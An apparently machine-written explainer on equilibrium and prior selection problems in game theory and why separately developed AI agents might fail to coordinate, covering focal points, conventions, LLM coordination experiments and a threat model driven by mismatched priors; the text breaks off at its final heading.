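# Equilibrium and prior selection problems: why multiple AI systems might fail to coordinate

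## What is the equilibrium selection problem, and how do players usually solve it?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In this field, an equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player would stick to their choice if they expected the others to stick to theirs. Many games have several equilibria, and the equilibrium selection problem is how players come to play the same one. Economists and philosophers have proposed formal rules for picking an equilibrium, as well as explanations of how people coordinate without such rules.

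A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player values each outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. In *Strategic equilibrium*, Eric van Damme (2002) traces the idea to the requirement that advice remain worth following once every player knows it. Suppose a book tells every player of every game what to do, and all the players have read it. If the book recommends anything other than a Nash equilibrium, at least one player does better by ignoring it. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, as long as players may randomise their choices (play "mixed" strategies).

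The argument works only if the book can single out one equilibrium to recommend, and games often have several. Suppose two drivers meet head-on on a narrow dirt road, and each must swerve. If both swerve to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass and get 8 each. If they choose differently, they crash and get 0. Both-left and both-right are Nash equilibria, and so is each driver tossing a coin, in which case they crash half the time. A driver can work out that left is the best reply to left and right is the best reply to right, but still not know which way to swerve. Knowing that the other driver is rational doesn't help, because the other driver has the same problem.

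### Pure coordination and bargaining

The drivers on the dirt road both want to pass safely, and neither cares which of the two safe ways they use. Both ways are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change would make one player better off without making another worse off. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game, in which the only difficulty is matching the other player's choice.

A bargaining problem is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. The textbook case is a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart but prefer different events. Suppose the one whose favourite they attend gets 3, the other gets 1, and both get 0 if they go to different events. Attending either event together is an equilibrium, but each player has a reason to push for their own favourite. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their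 own favourite with probability 3/4. They then meet with probability 3/8, and each has an expected payoff of 3/4, which is less than the 1 that either could get by agreeing to attend the other's favourite.

Bargaining over money has the same structure but many more equilibria. In a game that Nash studied in 1953, two players each name a demand, and both get what they asked for if the demands are compatible. If they are dividing a dollar, every pair of demands that adds up to exactly a dollar is an equilibrium, including 50/50 and 90/10. Nash proposed selecting the equilibrium with the largest product of the players' gains. For two risk-neutral players who get nothing if they disagree, that is the even split. For the couple, the two outings tie because the product is 3 for both.

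### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The most ambitious attempt to write van Damme's imaginary book is *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. They wanted a single recommendation for each game, based only on the game's mathematical structure, not its context. This restriction is severe because a symmetric game must then have a symmetric solution, so the couple get the mixed equilibrium and usually end up in different places.

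When the equilibria differ in structure, Harsanyi and Selten compared them in two ways. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant over another if it gives every player more. It is risk-dominant if, roughly, it is the safer choice when players are unsure which of the two the others will aim for. The two criteria can conflict, and the standard example is the Stag Hunt, which goes back to a story by Rousseau. Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

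| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Joint stag and joint hare are both equilibria, and joint stag is payoff-dominant. But suppose a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average, and hunting hare is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3, so a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare should hunt hare.

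Harsanyi and Selten's formal test for such two-player games uses deviation losses, the amounts players lose by abandoning an equilibrium alone. A hunter who switches to hare while the other keeps hunting stag gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A hunter who switches to stag while the other keeps hunting hare gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. The test multiplies the two players' losses at each equilibrium, which gives 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare. The equilibrium with the larger product, here hare, is risk-dominant.

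The 1988 theory put payoff dominance first, and so selected the stag. The argument for this is that the hunters know they would agree on the stag if they could talk, so they can each choose it without talking. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) argued that this comes close to assuming collective rationality instead of deriving it from individual choice. Their counterexample was a bet in which a player who accepts wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the better equilibrium, but the bet is only worthwhile for a player who is more than 90% confident that the stranger will accept. They thought many people would hesitate even after a conversation.

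Communication can help players coordinate, although the game theorist Robert Aumann had argued that it should not. In the Stag Hunt above, a hunter who plans to hunt stag wants the other to do so too. So does a hunter who secretly plans to hunt hare, because a hare hunter gets 3 beside a stag hunter and only 2 beside another hare hunter. Both kinds of hunter would say "let's hunt stag", so the words carry no information. Yet when Charness tested a variant of the game in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, subjects mostly failed to reach the efficient outcome without communication, but coordinated very well when one of them sent a signal and then chose an action. Aumann's argument still shows that the signal depends on the listener being willing to take it at face value.

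Harsanyi and Selten conceded in the postscript of their book that their reasons for ranking payoff dominance first were not compelling. Seven years later, Harsanyi (1995) proposed a different solution in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*. It estimates a theoretical probability for every equilibrium from the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, and selects the most probable equilibrium. Van Damme reports that the new theory compares all the equilibria by their riskiness, without comparing their payoffs, so it favours hunting hare in the Stag Hunt.

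A 1993 model by Hans Carlsson and van Damme gives independent support for risk dominance. Joint hare pays each hunter an unknown number *x*, and a hare hunter whose partner chases the stag gets *x* + 1. The game in the table is the case *x* = 2. Each hunter sees *x* with a little noise. If *x* is below 0, stag is better whatever the other does, and if *x* is above 3, hare is. A hunter who sees a value just under 3 knows that the other may have seen one above 3 and would then certainly hunt hare, so hare becomes the better choice there too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower values, and so on down, while similar reasoning starting from 0 makes stag the better choice at progressively higher values. The two regions meet at the value where a hunter who thinks the other equally likely to choose stag or hare is indifferent between them: 4 × ½ = *x* + ½, or *x* = 3/2. At *x* = 2 both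 therefore hunt hare, although both are practically certain that joint stag would give them double the payoff of joint hare.

These approaches can disagree when there are three players. Suppose that stag yields 1 if all three hunters choose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always yields 0.35. Harsanyi and Selten's full definition of risk dominance selects stag, because its cut-off for three players is a hare payoff of about 0.38. The noisy-payoff model selects hare, because its cut-off is one divided by the number of players, here 1/3. Werner Güth's rule, which compares products of deviation losses, selects stag because its cut-off is 1/2 for any number of hunters. So two players could agree to choose by riskiness and still choose differently. Van Damme's survey ends with a 1996 proof by Norde and colleagues that makes a universal rule look unlikely. They showed that no rule narrower than Nash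 equilibrium can always give an answer, have a lone player maximise their payoff, and stay consistent. Consistency means that when some players are committed to their part of a solution, the rule still selects the same solution's actions for the rest.

### Focal points

People often coordinate without any such theory. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Players look for a focal point, an equilibrium that they expect each other to choose because it stands out. It may stand out because of something unrelated to payoffs, such as a name, a position on a list or a landmark. Harsanyi and Selten's approach leaves out such details.

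Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested the idea with questions such as "name a year" and "name a city in England". They asked some participants for the first answer that came to mind, and many gave the year of their birth or their home town. They promised others money for giving the same answer as an anonymous partner, and most of these wrote 1990, the year of the experiment, and London. The comparison rules out the explanation that people matched because they happen to think of the same things. Their first thoughts differed, and they set those aside when they had to guess what a stranger would guess.

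In that experiment, nobody gained more from one answer than from another. The *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*, by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, gives instructions for games in which players did. In one, subjects imagined that they and a University of Chicago student could each go to the Sears Tower or to the AT&T Building across the street, and that each would get $100 if they met. In an altered version, meeting at the Sears Tower paid Player 1 $100 and Player 2 $110, and meeting at the AT&T Building reversed the amounts. Another game used real money and the labels X and Y. Two anonymous students from the same class got $5 each if their choices matched. In the altered version, one got $5 and the other $6, with X favouring one player and Y the other. They got nothing if their choices differed.

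*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008) found that players often coordinated on the salient label when payoffs were equal. When payoffs were unequal, even by a very small amount, labels were much less effective and miscoordination was common. In the X–Y game, a student gives up one dollar by accepting the other player's preferred label, but loses at least five by failing to match.

The mixed equilibrium of the $5/$6 game gives a baseline for how players would do with no focal point. Each player chooses the option that favours them with probability 6/11, so they match with probability 60/121, slightly less than if each chose by coin toss. A later experiment, *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, found success rates close to the mixed-equilibrium level in unequal games, and larger stakes did not raise them. In equal games, larger stakes led more players to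 choose the salient label.

Part of the explanation seems to be that unequal payoffs change how people think about the game. In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, van Elten and Penczynski (2019) gave subjects a reason to explain their choices to others in their own group, and studied the explanations. When payoffs were equal, many subjects reasoned as a team and asked what "we" should do. When payoffs were unequal, they turned to what economists call level-*k* reasoning, in which a player guesses what the other will do on impulse and responds to that, or assumes the other has already reasoned this way and responds to the resulting choice. This can easily prevent coordination. If each player expects the other to go for the extra dollar, both will concede it, and they will fail to coordinate just as they would if both went for it.

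### Conventions

Drivers on real roads can follow what earlier drivers have settled on, so they don't need to search for a focal point at every bend. Sugden points out in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* that David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains many of the key ideas about how this happens. The philosopher David Lewis gave the modern account in *Convention* (1969). He defines a convention as a regularity in how the members of a population behave in a recurring coordination problem. They conform to it, they expect one another to conform, and each prefers to conform provided that the others do. All of them know this, and know that the others know it. The regularity is a convention because some other regularity would also have worked. People don't need to have agreed to it, because precedent is enough to make last time's solution stand out.

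Lewis's account explains why conventions persist, but it is less able to explain which convention a population adopts. The economist Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) addresses that question with a model in which members of a large population meet in pairs to play the same game repeatedly. Each player looks at a sample of recent encounters and, apart from an occasional mistake, chooses the best reply to what others have been doing. Chance decides the early rounds, but once enough of the remembered encounters follow the same pattern, everyone's best reply is to follow it too, and it becomes the convention. Two populations that play the same game and learn in the same way can therefore settle on different conventions, such as driving on the left or on the right.

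Mistakes can still tip a population from one convention to another, but more easily in one direction than the other. Suppose the hunters from the table each look at ten recent encounters. Stag is the best reply only if at least seven of the ten partners hunted stag. A hunter in a hare convention will therefore switch only after seeing seven mistakes, while one in a stag convention will switch after seeing four. If mistakes are rare, seven together are far less likely than four, so over a very long run the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare. This is the risk-dominant equilibrium, and the population reaches it without anyone reasoning about risk. The result depends on how people learn, however. In models where players copy whoever has done well instead of working out a best reply, the population can settle on stag.

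All these solutions require the players to share a criterion, a sense of what stands out, or a history before they meet. If one hunter has learned the 1988 theory and the other has learned Harsanyi's 1995 revision, the first hunts stag and gets 0 while the second hunts hare and gets 3, even though both followed a serious theory of rational play. London is an obvious answer only to people who expect their partner to find it obvious. An English driver and a French driver who meet on an unmarked road will crash if each keeps to the side that has always worked at home.

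## Why might AI systems built by different developers settle on different equilibria?

Companies that train AI systems separately may later release them into the same markets, negotiations and conflicts, where the systems would meet much as the English and French drivers do. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, set out a research agenda for preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between very powerful AI systems, including destructive conflict and extortion. He noted there that players can crash simply because they have selected different equilibria. In April 2020 he developed this point into a model in the post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, where "multipolar" means that several developers deploy powerful systems.

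### The learning game

The players in Clifton's learning game are the principals, the developers or owners on whose behalf AI agents act. Each principal moves only once, choosing an agent to deploy at the same time as the others choose theirs. An agent here is a learning algorithm, a rule that turns everything observed so far into a next action. It can learn about the other agents and adapt to them, but its designers have decided in advance how it will do so.

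A principal's payoff is its expected long-run reward, which depends on all the agents deployed. If two principals deploy agents σ₁ and σ₂, principal 1's payoff is V₁(σ₁, σ₂). The pair is a learning equilibrium if neither principal could get a higher payoff by deploying a different agent while the other principal's agent stayed the same. For principal 1, this means that V₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ V₁(σ, σ₂) for every agent σ it could have deployed. A learning equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which each principal's strategy is the agent it deploys.

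Clifton assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its principal values. Nobody knows how to build such an agent reliably, but the assumption separates coordination failures from alignment failures. Any failure that remains in the model comes from how the agents interact, so aligning each agent perfectly with its own principal would not prevent it.

Ideally, the principals would want the outcome to be the best one according to some welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for all players together, so that every principal can accept it. They would also want the agents to be in equilibrium, so that no principal has a reason to replace their agent. But many different sets of agents can meet both conditions.

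Clifton shows how large the choice is with a lopsided version of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can give way (C) or hold firm (D). If only player 1 gives way, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. If only player 2 gives way, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. If both hold firm, they crash, which is worse for each than giving way.

Suppose the two players repeat this game forever and care about their average payoff. By the folk theorems, the repeated game then has a Nash equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that some pattern of moves can produce, provided each player gets at least what they can guarantee themselves alone. Here, player 1 can guarantee −1.5 and player 2 can guarantee −1 by always giving way. In such an equilibrium, both players follow the pattern, and each responds to any departure by holding firm for a long time. A player who departs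 may gain for a round but then gets no more than the guaranteed amount for many rounds, so departing doesn't raise their average payoff.

In one such pattern, the players take strict turns giving way, which gives player 1 an average payoff of 1.75 and player 2 an average of 0.5. In another, player 1 gives way twelve times for every seven times that player 2 does, and each averages 17/19, or about 0.9. Alternation gives the players equal turns and a larger total payoff, while the twelve-to-seven pattern gives them equal payoffs. Player 2 might also demand more than it gets in either pattern, because it can push player 1 down to −1.5, while player 1 can only push player 2 down to −1.

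A clash between these patterns is easy to construct, though the post doesn't play one out. Suppose player 1's agent alternates, starting by giving way, while player 2's agent holds firm for twelve rounds and then gives way for seven. In the first twelve rounds, they avoid a crash in every odd-numbered round, but both hold firm in every even-numbered round, so they crash six times even if neither reacts. If they do react, they crash more often. After round 2, each agent has seen the other break the pattern it expected, and the punishment for that is to hold firm. Both then hold firm from round 3 onwards and crash every round until the punishment ends. The threat that keeps each equilibrium stable therefore causes more crashes when the agents play different equilibria.

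Developers could agree on what is fair and still build agents that fail to coordinate. Suppose both choose alternation, where the agents take turns giving way, but each builds an agent that gives way in odd-numbered rounds. Both agents then give way in every odd round and crash in every even one. Alternation has the same long-run average payoffs whichever agent gives way first, so a welfare function that depends only on those averages can't rank one order above the other.

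Clifton applies this to two AI teams that each train a population of agents until it settles on a stable and fair way of playing. The agents cooperate well within their own population, but the two populations have probably settled on different equilibria, and the developers may discover this only when their agents meet. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had made a related point about AI systems interacting with people, who may not play any equilibrium at all. In Clifton's case, both sides play equilibrium strategies and still fail to coordinate, so he argues that testing an agent's safety in isolation is not enough.

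### Disagreement about what is fair

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov, Clifton and colleagues (2021) examined how far welfare functions can narrow the choice. They require a welfare function to be impartial, meaning that its score doesn't change if the players swap payoffs. This excludes some equilibria. For example, if one equilibrium gives payoffs of (15, 10) and another gives (1, 11), the second has a smaller total, a lower minimum payoff and more inequality, so no impartial welfare function would favour it.

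In symmetric bargaining problems, impartiality is enough to select an outcome. Suppose the couple can go to a Bach or a Stravinsky concert, and if they go together, each gets 3 at their preferred concert and 2 at the other. If they toss a coin that both can see, each expects 2.5, and every impartial welfare function can recommend that. The problem is harder when the payoffs are asymmetric, for example when going to Bach together pays (4, 1), going to Stravinsky together pays (2, 2), and going to different concerts pays nothing.

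| | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both go to Bach** | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| **Both go to Stravinsky** | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| **Fair coin between them** | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

The sum favours Bach, the minimum favours Stravinsky, and the product, which is Nash's rule, favours the coin. People can defend each as fair. If one developer trains its agent to maximise the sum and the other trains its agent to maximise the minimum, the first agent goes to Bach, the second to Stravinsky, and both get nothing.

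Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, a conflict between agents built to follow different but defensible welfare functions. It differs from cheating because neither agent can gain by failing to match the other. Self-interest may still play a part, however. Under the sum, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1, while under the minimum each gets 2, so each developer has a reason to be persuaded by the principle that favours it.

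### What developers could agree on in advance

Clifton's post proposes three remedies, each requiring less agreement between the principals than the last. They could build a single agent together, which would remove the problems of choosing and enforcing a bargain. They could keep separate agents but agree on the full set of them, so that the agents jointly maximise one welfare function and punish departures from the plan. Or they could agree only on a procedure for their agents to use in high-stakes encounters, with a shared standard for judging proposals and a penalty for refusing the fairest one.

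A commenter on the post objected that principals who could coordinate their agents completely would not need two agents. Another replied that principals may be able to agree in advance on how to handle only a fraction of the situations their agents could face. The third remedy is meant for that case. The principals have a motive to use it because they all lose from a crash, whatever their views on fairness.

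The "careful commitments" example in Clifton's agenda shows how such a procedure might work and how it could fail. Two agents want a prize worth 1 to each of them, and both can bind themselves irrevocably. Each could commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up the whole prize, but if both do this, both must carry out their threats. An agent could instead make a milder commitment, to carry out the threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize.

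To judge whether the milder commitment is attractive, the agents need to estimate what they would get without it. Clifton suggests using the mixed equilibrium of the original game. In the agenda's version of Chicken, the players get 0 each if neither makes the harsh commitment, 1 and −1 if only one does, and −10 each if both do. In the mixed equilibrium, each player makes the harsh commitment one time in ten and has an expected payoff of −0.1. Both would do better with any division of the prize, so the comparison gives them a reason to split it but doesn't determine how.

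To choose a split, the agents need a bargaining solution, a formula that picks one split from those available. If both use the same formula and the same estimates of each other's payoffs, they commit to the same split and neither carries out its threat. But suppose player 1's agent uses a formula that divides the prize evenly, while player 2's agent uses one that gives player 2 60% of it. Their demands add up to 110% of the prize, so both carry out their threats. Clifton acknowledges that the scheme is brittle in this way, and that slightly different estimates of the payoffs could also break it. He suggests that agents could commit to a more forgiving procedure, such as taking turns to make offers. This would reduce the selection problem but not eliminate it, because the developers would still have to choose compatible procedures.

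### Would separately trained models really differ?

The argument so far assumes that agents trained by different developers will have different habits. This may not hold for language models, which learn from much the same body of human writing. They may have absorbed the same focal points, just as strangers in England could all answer "London", in which case nobody would need to arrange anything.

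In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can coordinate in this way. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main version, they told each model that it would score only if another language model chose the same option. They measured success as the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1. On the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.85, Meta's Llama models 2.24 and Alibaba's Qwen models 1.92.

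Those model scores come from comparing answers within one family. When the researchers pooled Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Coordination was substantially better within a single family. Shared human text therefore gives models from different developers some common ground, but less than models from the same family have.

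Models and people sometimes chose different answers. Offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Offered a list of prizes, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money, while models most often chose chocolate. Models also often picked the first option. That works if both agents see the same list in the same order, but the experimenters had shuffled the lists, and agents built by different companies may receive quite different descriptions of the same situation.

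Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning did not reliably improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then picked the first item anyway. The drivers on the dirt road could not work out which side to take by reasoning either. A prompt that described the partner as someone from the same city and asked the model to choose accordingly worked much better, bringing mixed groups of models up to human performance or beyond. But every model received that hint, so it worked like a small agreement made in advance.

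These questions gave both players the same reward. The same researchers also used a game with conflicting interests, in which two players on a board each decide who should get each disk in a set. If they agree about a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Two players who each claim every disk do terribly. Pairs made up of a language model and a person together earned about 61 points, compared with about 51 for two people. The model played much like a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player. So when the layout of a problem suggests an obvious division, an AI system can find it and settle a bargaining problem with a very different kind of partner.

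There is less direct evidence on bargaining between different developers' models than the number of experiments suggests. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Their coordination rates all fell between 0.62 and 0.85, but similar rates don't show that the models follow the same conventions. The rate measures how often a model's choices match its opponent's, so drivers in England and drivers in France would both score perfectly among themselves, despite driving on opposite sides of the road. The coordination category also includes matching pennies, where a match is a win for one player and a loss for the other. The models also played Battle of the Sexes, the game about the couple's evening, but the paper doesn't report its results separately. Only 16 models, mostly cheaper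 ones, played against one another, while the nine most advanced played only against fixed strategies.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Two Llama and two Qwen models played Battle of the Sexes and three other games for 50 rounds, both against copies of themselves and in every mixed pairing. When the prompt asked only for an action, the pairs that coordinated almost always settled on player A's preferred option, although player B's prompt showed that B would do better with the other. This looks like a shared convention, which supports the objection, but it may be fragile because player A's favourite was also listed first. When the models reasoned before choosing, those in player B's position began to choose their own favourite and coordination declined. Crawford and colleagues' human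 subjects also had trouble coordinating once the payoffs were unequal.

Affonso found much larger differences in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. A model's cooperation rate was better predicted by which company developed it than by its size or reasoning ability. Rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though these two aren't strictly comparable because the models faced different sets of opponents. Among the 16 models that faced the same opponents, rates ranged from 1.5% to 56.8%.

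The models also followed different plans over time. In the last of ten rounds, when nobody could retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. These differences matter for Clifton's argument because the equilibria in the folk theorem consist of rules about when to cooperate, when to punish and for how long. Behavior also changes from one release to the next, so even two agents from the same company may behave differently. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

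Using identical models would not solve everything either. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model, and let them play once without communicating. A score of 0 meant doing no better than the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 meant the best joint outcome and −1 the worst. Most models did well when they had to choose the same action. When they had to choose different actions, several of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5, because both copies reasoned to the same choice. In Chicken, one such game, one driver must give way and the other must not, and most of the open-weight models scored close to 0. The two most capable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games, which suggests that better models may find ways to divide the roles.

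Differences between developers can even help when agents can talk to each other. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports negotiation experiments in which mixed pairs often did better than pairs of identical models, though the advantage shrank as the two sides' goals became more compatible. In the most competitive condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together reached a joint efficiency of 79.8%, compared with 68.2% and 63.7% when each negotiated with a copy of itself. These agents could still adjust to each other as they talked, whereas the agents in Clifton's careful-commitments example have already bound themselves to a split.

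## How can different prior beliefs turn a threat into a conflict?

Two agents can agree on what is fair and still end up in conflict because they hold different beliefs about each other. Each usually has private information, meaning things it knows about itself that the other doesn't, such as what it values, what it can do and whether it is bluffing. The other agent can only assign probabilities to these things, starting from a prior, which is what it believes before seeing the relevant evidence. Clifton's post on multipolar deployment therefore pairs equilibrium selection with the problem of prior selection, which is how separately built agents come to hold compatible priors about each other's private information.

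### Games with private information

The standard method for analysing such games comes from Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), and it avoids an infinite regress of beliefs. Suppose two firms are setting prices and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on without end.

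Harsanyi replaced the regress with an imaginary lottery. Before the game starts, chance assigns each player a type, consisting of everything the player privately knows. A firm's type would include its costs, its financial resources and how much it has found out about its rival. Each player sees only their own type, but they all know the lottery's probabilities. Suppose both firms have low costs with probability 40%, both have high costs with probability 40%, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 10%. A low-cost firm then concludes that its rival has low costs with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80%, while a high-cost firm concludes that its rival has low costs with probability 20%. Each firm can work out what its rival would believe in every case, which avoids the regress.

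The lottery's probabilities are a common prior, a single prior that all players share and know that they share. Players may still hold different beliefs during the game, but only because they have seen different things. A strategy now specifies an action for every type a player might be. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no type of any player could expect to gain by acting differently. For player 1 of type t₁, using strategy s₁ against s₂, this means that

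Σ P(t₂ | t₁) V₁(s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂)) ≥ Σ P(t₂ | t₁) V₁(a, s₂(t₂))

for every other action *a*, where the sums run over player 2's possible types and P is the common prior.

Harsanyi knew that players' actual beliefs might not fit any single lottery. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, he showed that the lottery is essentially unique when one exists, and argued that analysts should assume one unless they have special reasons not to. He also extended the theory to "inconsistent" games, in which no common prior can account for the players' beliefs.

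### Must rational agents share a prior?

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why most economists followed Harsanyi's advice. The standard theory of rational choice, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, derives utilities and probabilities separately for each person. Economists readily accept that two rational people can want different things, but they rarely assume that those people start from different probabilities.

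Robert Aumann defended the common prior assumption by arguing that differences in probabilities should reflect only differences in information. But he had also proved a theorem that critics used against the assumption. If two people share a prior, and the probability each assigns to some event is common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Morris thought this was perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors, because apparently rational people disagree in public all the time.

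In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman replied that the theorem requires more than a shared prior. For example, people must also have common knowledge of which prior they share. He constructed cases in which people have the same prior and common knowledge of each other's opinions but still disagree, so public disagreement doesn't prove that priors differ. This is little help to players in a Bayesian game, because Harsanyi's method requires them to know which prior they share.

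Another argument for common priors is based on where priors come from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, imagined two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, only because their priors differ. He showed that if each astronomer's prior is consistent with their beliefs about its origin, neither can think that nature was equally likely to have swapped their priors whether or not the universe is finite. Each must believe that their own prior tracks the truth better. That is hard to believe if their priors differ because one of them happened to inherit, say, a gene for optimism. An AI agent whose prior came from an accident of training would face the same challenge, but Hanson's condition wouldn't determine which prior it should adopt instead.

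Clifton claims only that agents built by different principals won't share a prior by default, so his argument doesn't depend on settling this debate. Many priors are reasonable for an agent with limited computing power, whose "beliefs" may be some complicated property of a neural network. Beliefs about other agents' private information are also especially hard to learn from observation. Even if two agents had the same prior, they might not know it.

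### How a threat goes wrong

Game theory can still make predictions when agents lack a common prior, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the claim that "anything can happen" in that case. Clifton's example of a threat shows which differences in belief can lead to conflict. One agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target, and threatens to do something terrible if the Target refuses. The payoffs below come from Clifton's research agenda, with the Target's first.

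| | Threaten | Don't threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Refuse** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs in the bottom-left cell apply only if the Threatener carries out its threat. But once the Target has refused, doing so lowers the Threatener's payoff by 2 and gains it nothing. A Threatener that is free to choose at that point will back down, so the threat is credible only if the Threatener has bound itself in advance. Only some Threateners can do this, and the Target doesn't know whether it faces one of them.

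Let p_Ta be the Target's credence (the probability it assigns) that the Threatener is committed. If the Target gives in, it gets −5. If it refuses, it gets −10 when the Threatener is committed and 0 when the Threatener is bluffing, so its expected payoff is −10 × p_Ta. It should therefore give in if p_Ta is above −5/−10 = 0.5.

The Threatener can do the same calculation, but it has to guess the Target's credence. Call its guess p_Th. A Threatener that can commit will do so if it expects the Target to give in, which means if p_Th is above 0.5. It therefore makes a threat, meets a refusal and carries the threat out when

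p_Th > V(give in)/V(carried out) > p_Ta,

where V is the Target's payoff. Suppose p_Th is 0.7 and p_Ta is 0.3. The Threatener thinks the Target expects −7 from refusing and will prefer to pay 5. The Target actually expects −3 from refusing, so it refuses. The Target ends up with −10 and the Threatener with −2, the worst outcome in the table for both.

| Threatener's guess (p_Th) | Target's credence (p_Ta) | Result if the Threatener can commit | Payoffs |
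|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Threat succeeds | −5, 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Threatener carries out the threat | −10, −2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | No threat | 0, 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | No threat | 0, 0 |

A common prior gives both agents the same credence, so the Threatener never has to carry out a threat. But it doesn't prevent extortion. If both agents start from a credence of 0.7, the Threatener makes its demand and the Target gives in, so the Target would much prefer a shared credence of 0.3.

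Whether the two credences fall on opposite sides of the threshold matters more than how far apart they are. Credences of 0.51 and 0.49 are enough for disaster, while 0.95 and 0.55 are harmless. Similar training might therefore make a clash less likely but wouldn't rule one out.

The example also depends on bluffing. If only committed agents made threats, the Target could infer commitment from the threat and would always give in. Its credence stays at 0.3 only if agents that can't commit make the same threat whenever they expect it to work.

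The model's Threatener acts on a single guess about the Target's credence, so it is more certain than a real one would be. Suppose a Threatener thinks the Target will give in with probability *g*. Its expected payoff from threatening is 5*g* − 2(1 − *g*), which is positive when *g* is above 2/7, or about 29%. With these payoffs, a Threatener could knowingly accept a risk of up to about 71% that it will have to carry out the threat.

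A common prior would not always prevent conflict. If the Target also had private information, for example about how much it would lose by giving in, the Threatener could know the odds perfectly and still threaten a Target that refuses. Clifton's agenda describes a model of war by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, in which two states don't know each other's military strength but share a prior over it. A peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough, because the settlement has to give each side as much as it would expect to gain by fighting if it were as strong as it could possibly be.

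The example also leaves out repeated demands, and the Target doesn't try to bind itself to refuse or to deflect the threat onto a surrogate goal, a harmless substitute for what it really values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes that players in a Bayesian game conventionally assume that everyone else chooses optimally, but a real Threatener would also have to consider that the Target might miscalculate.

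### Why more evidence may not help

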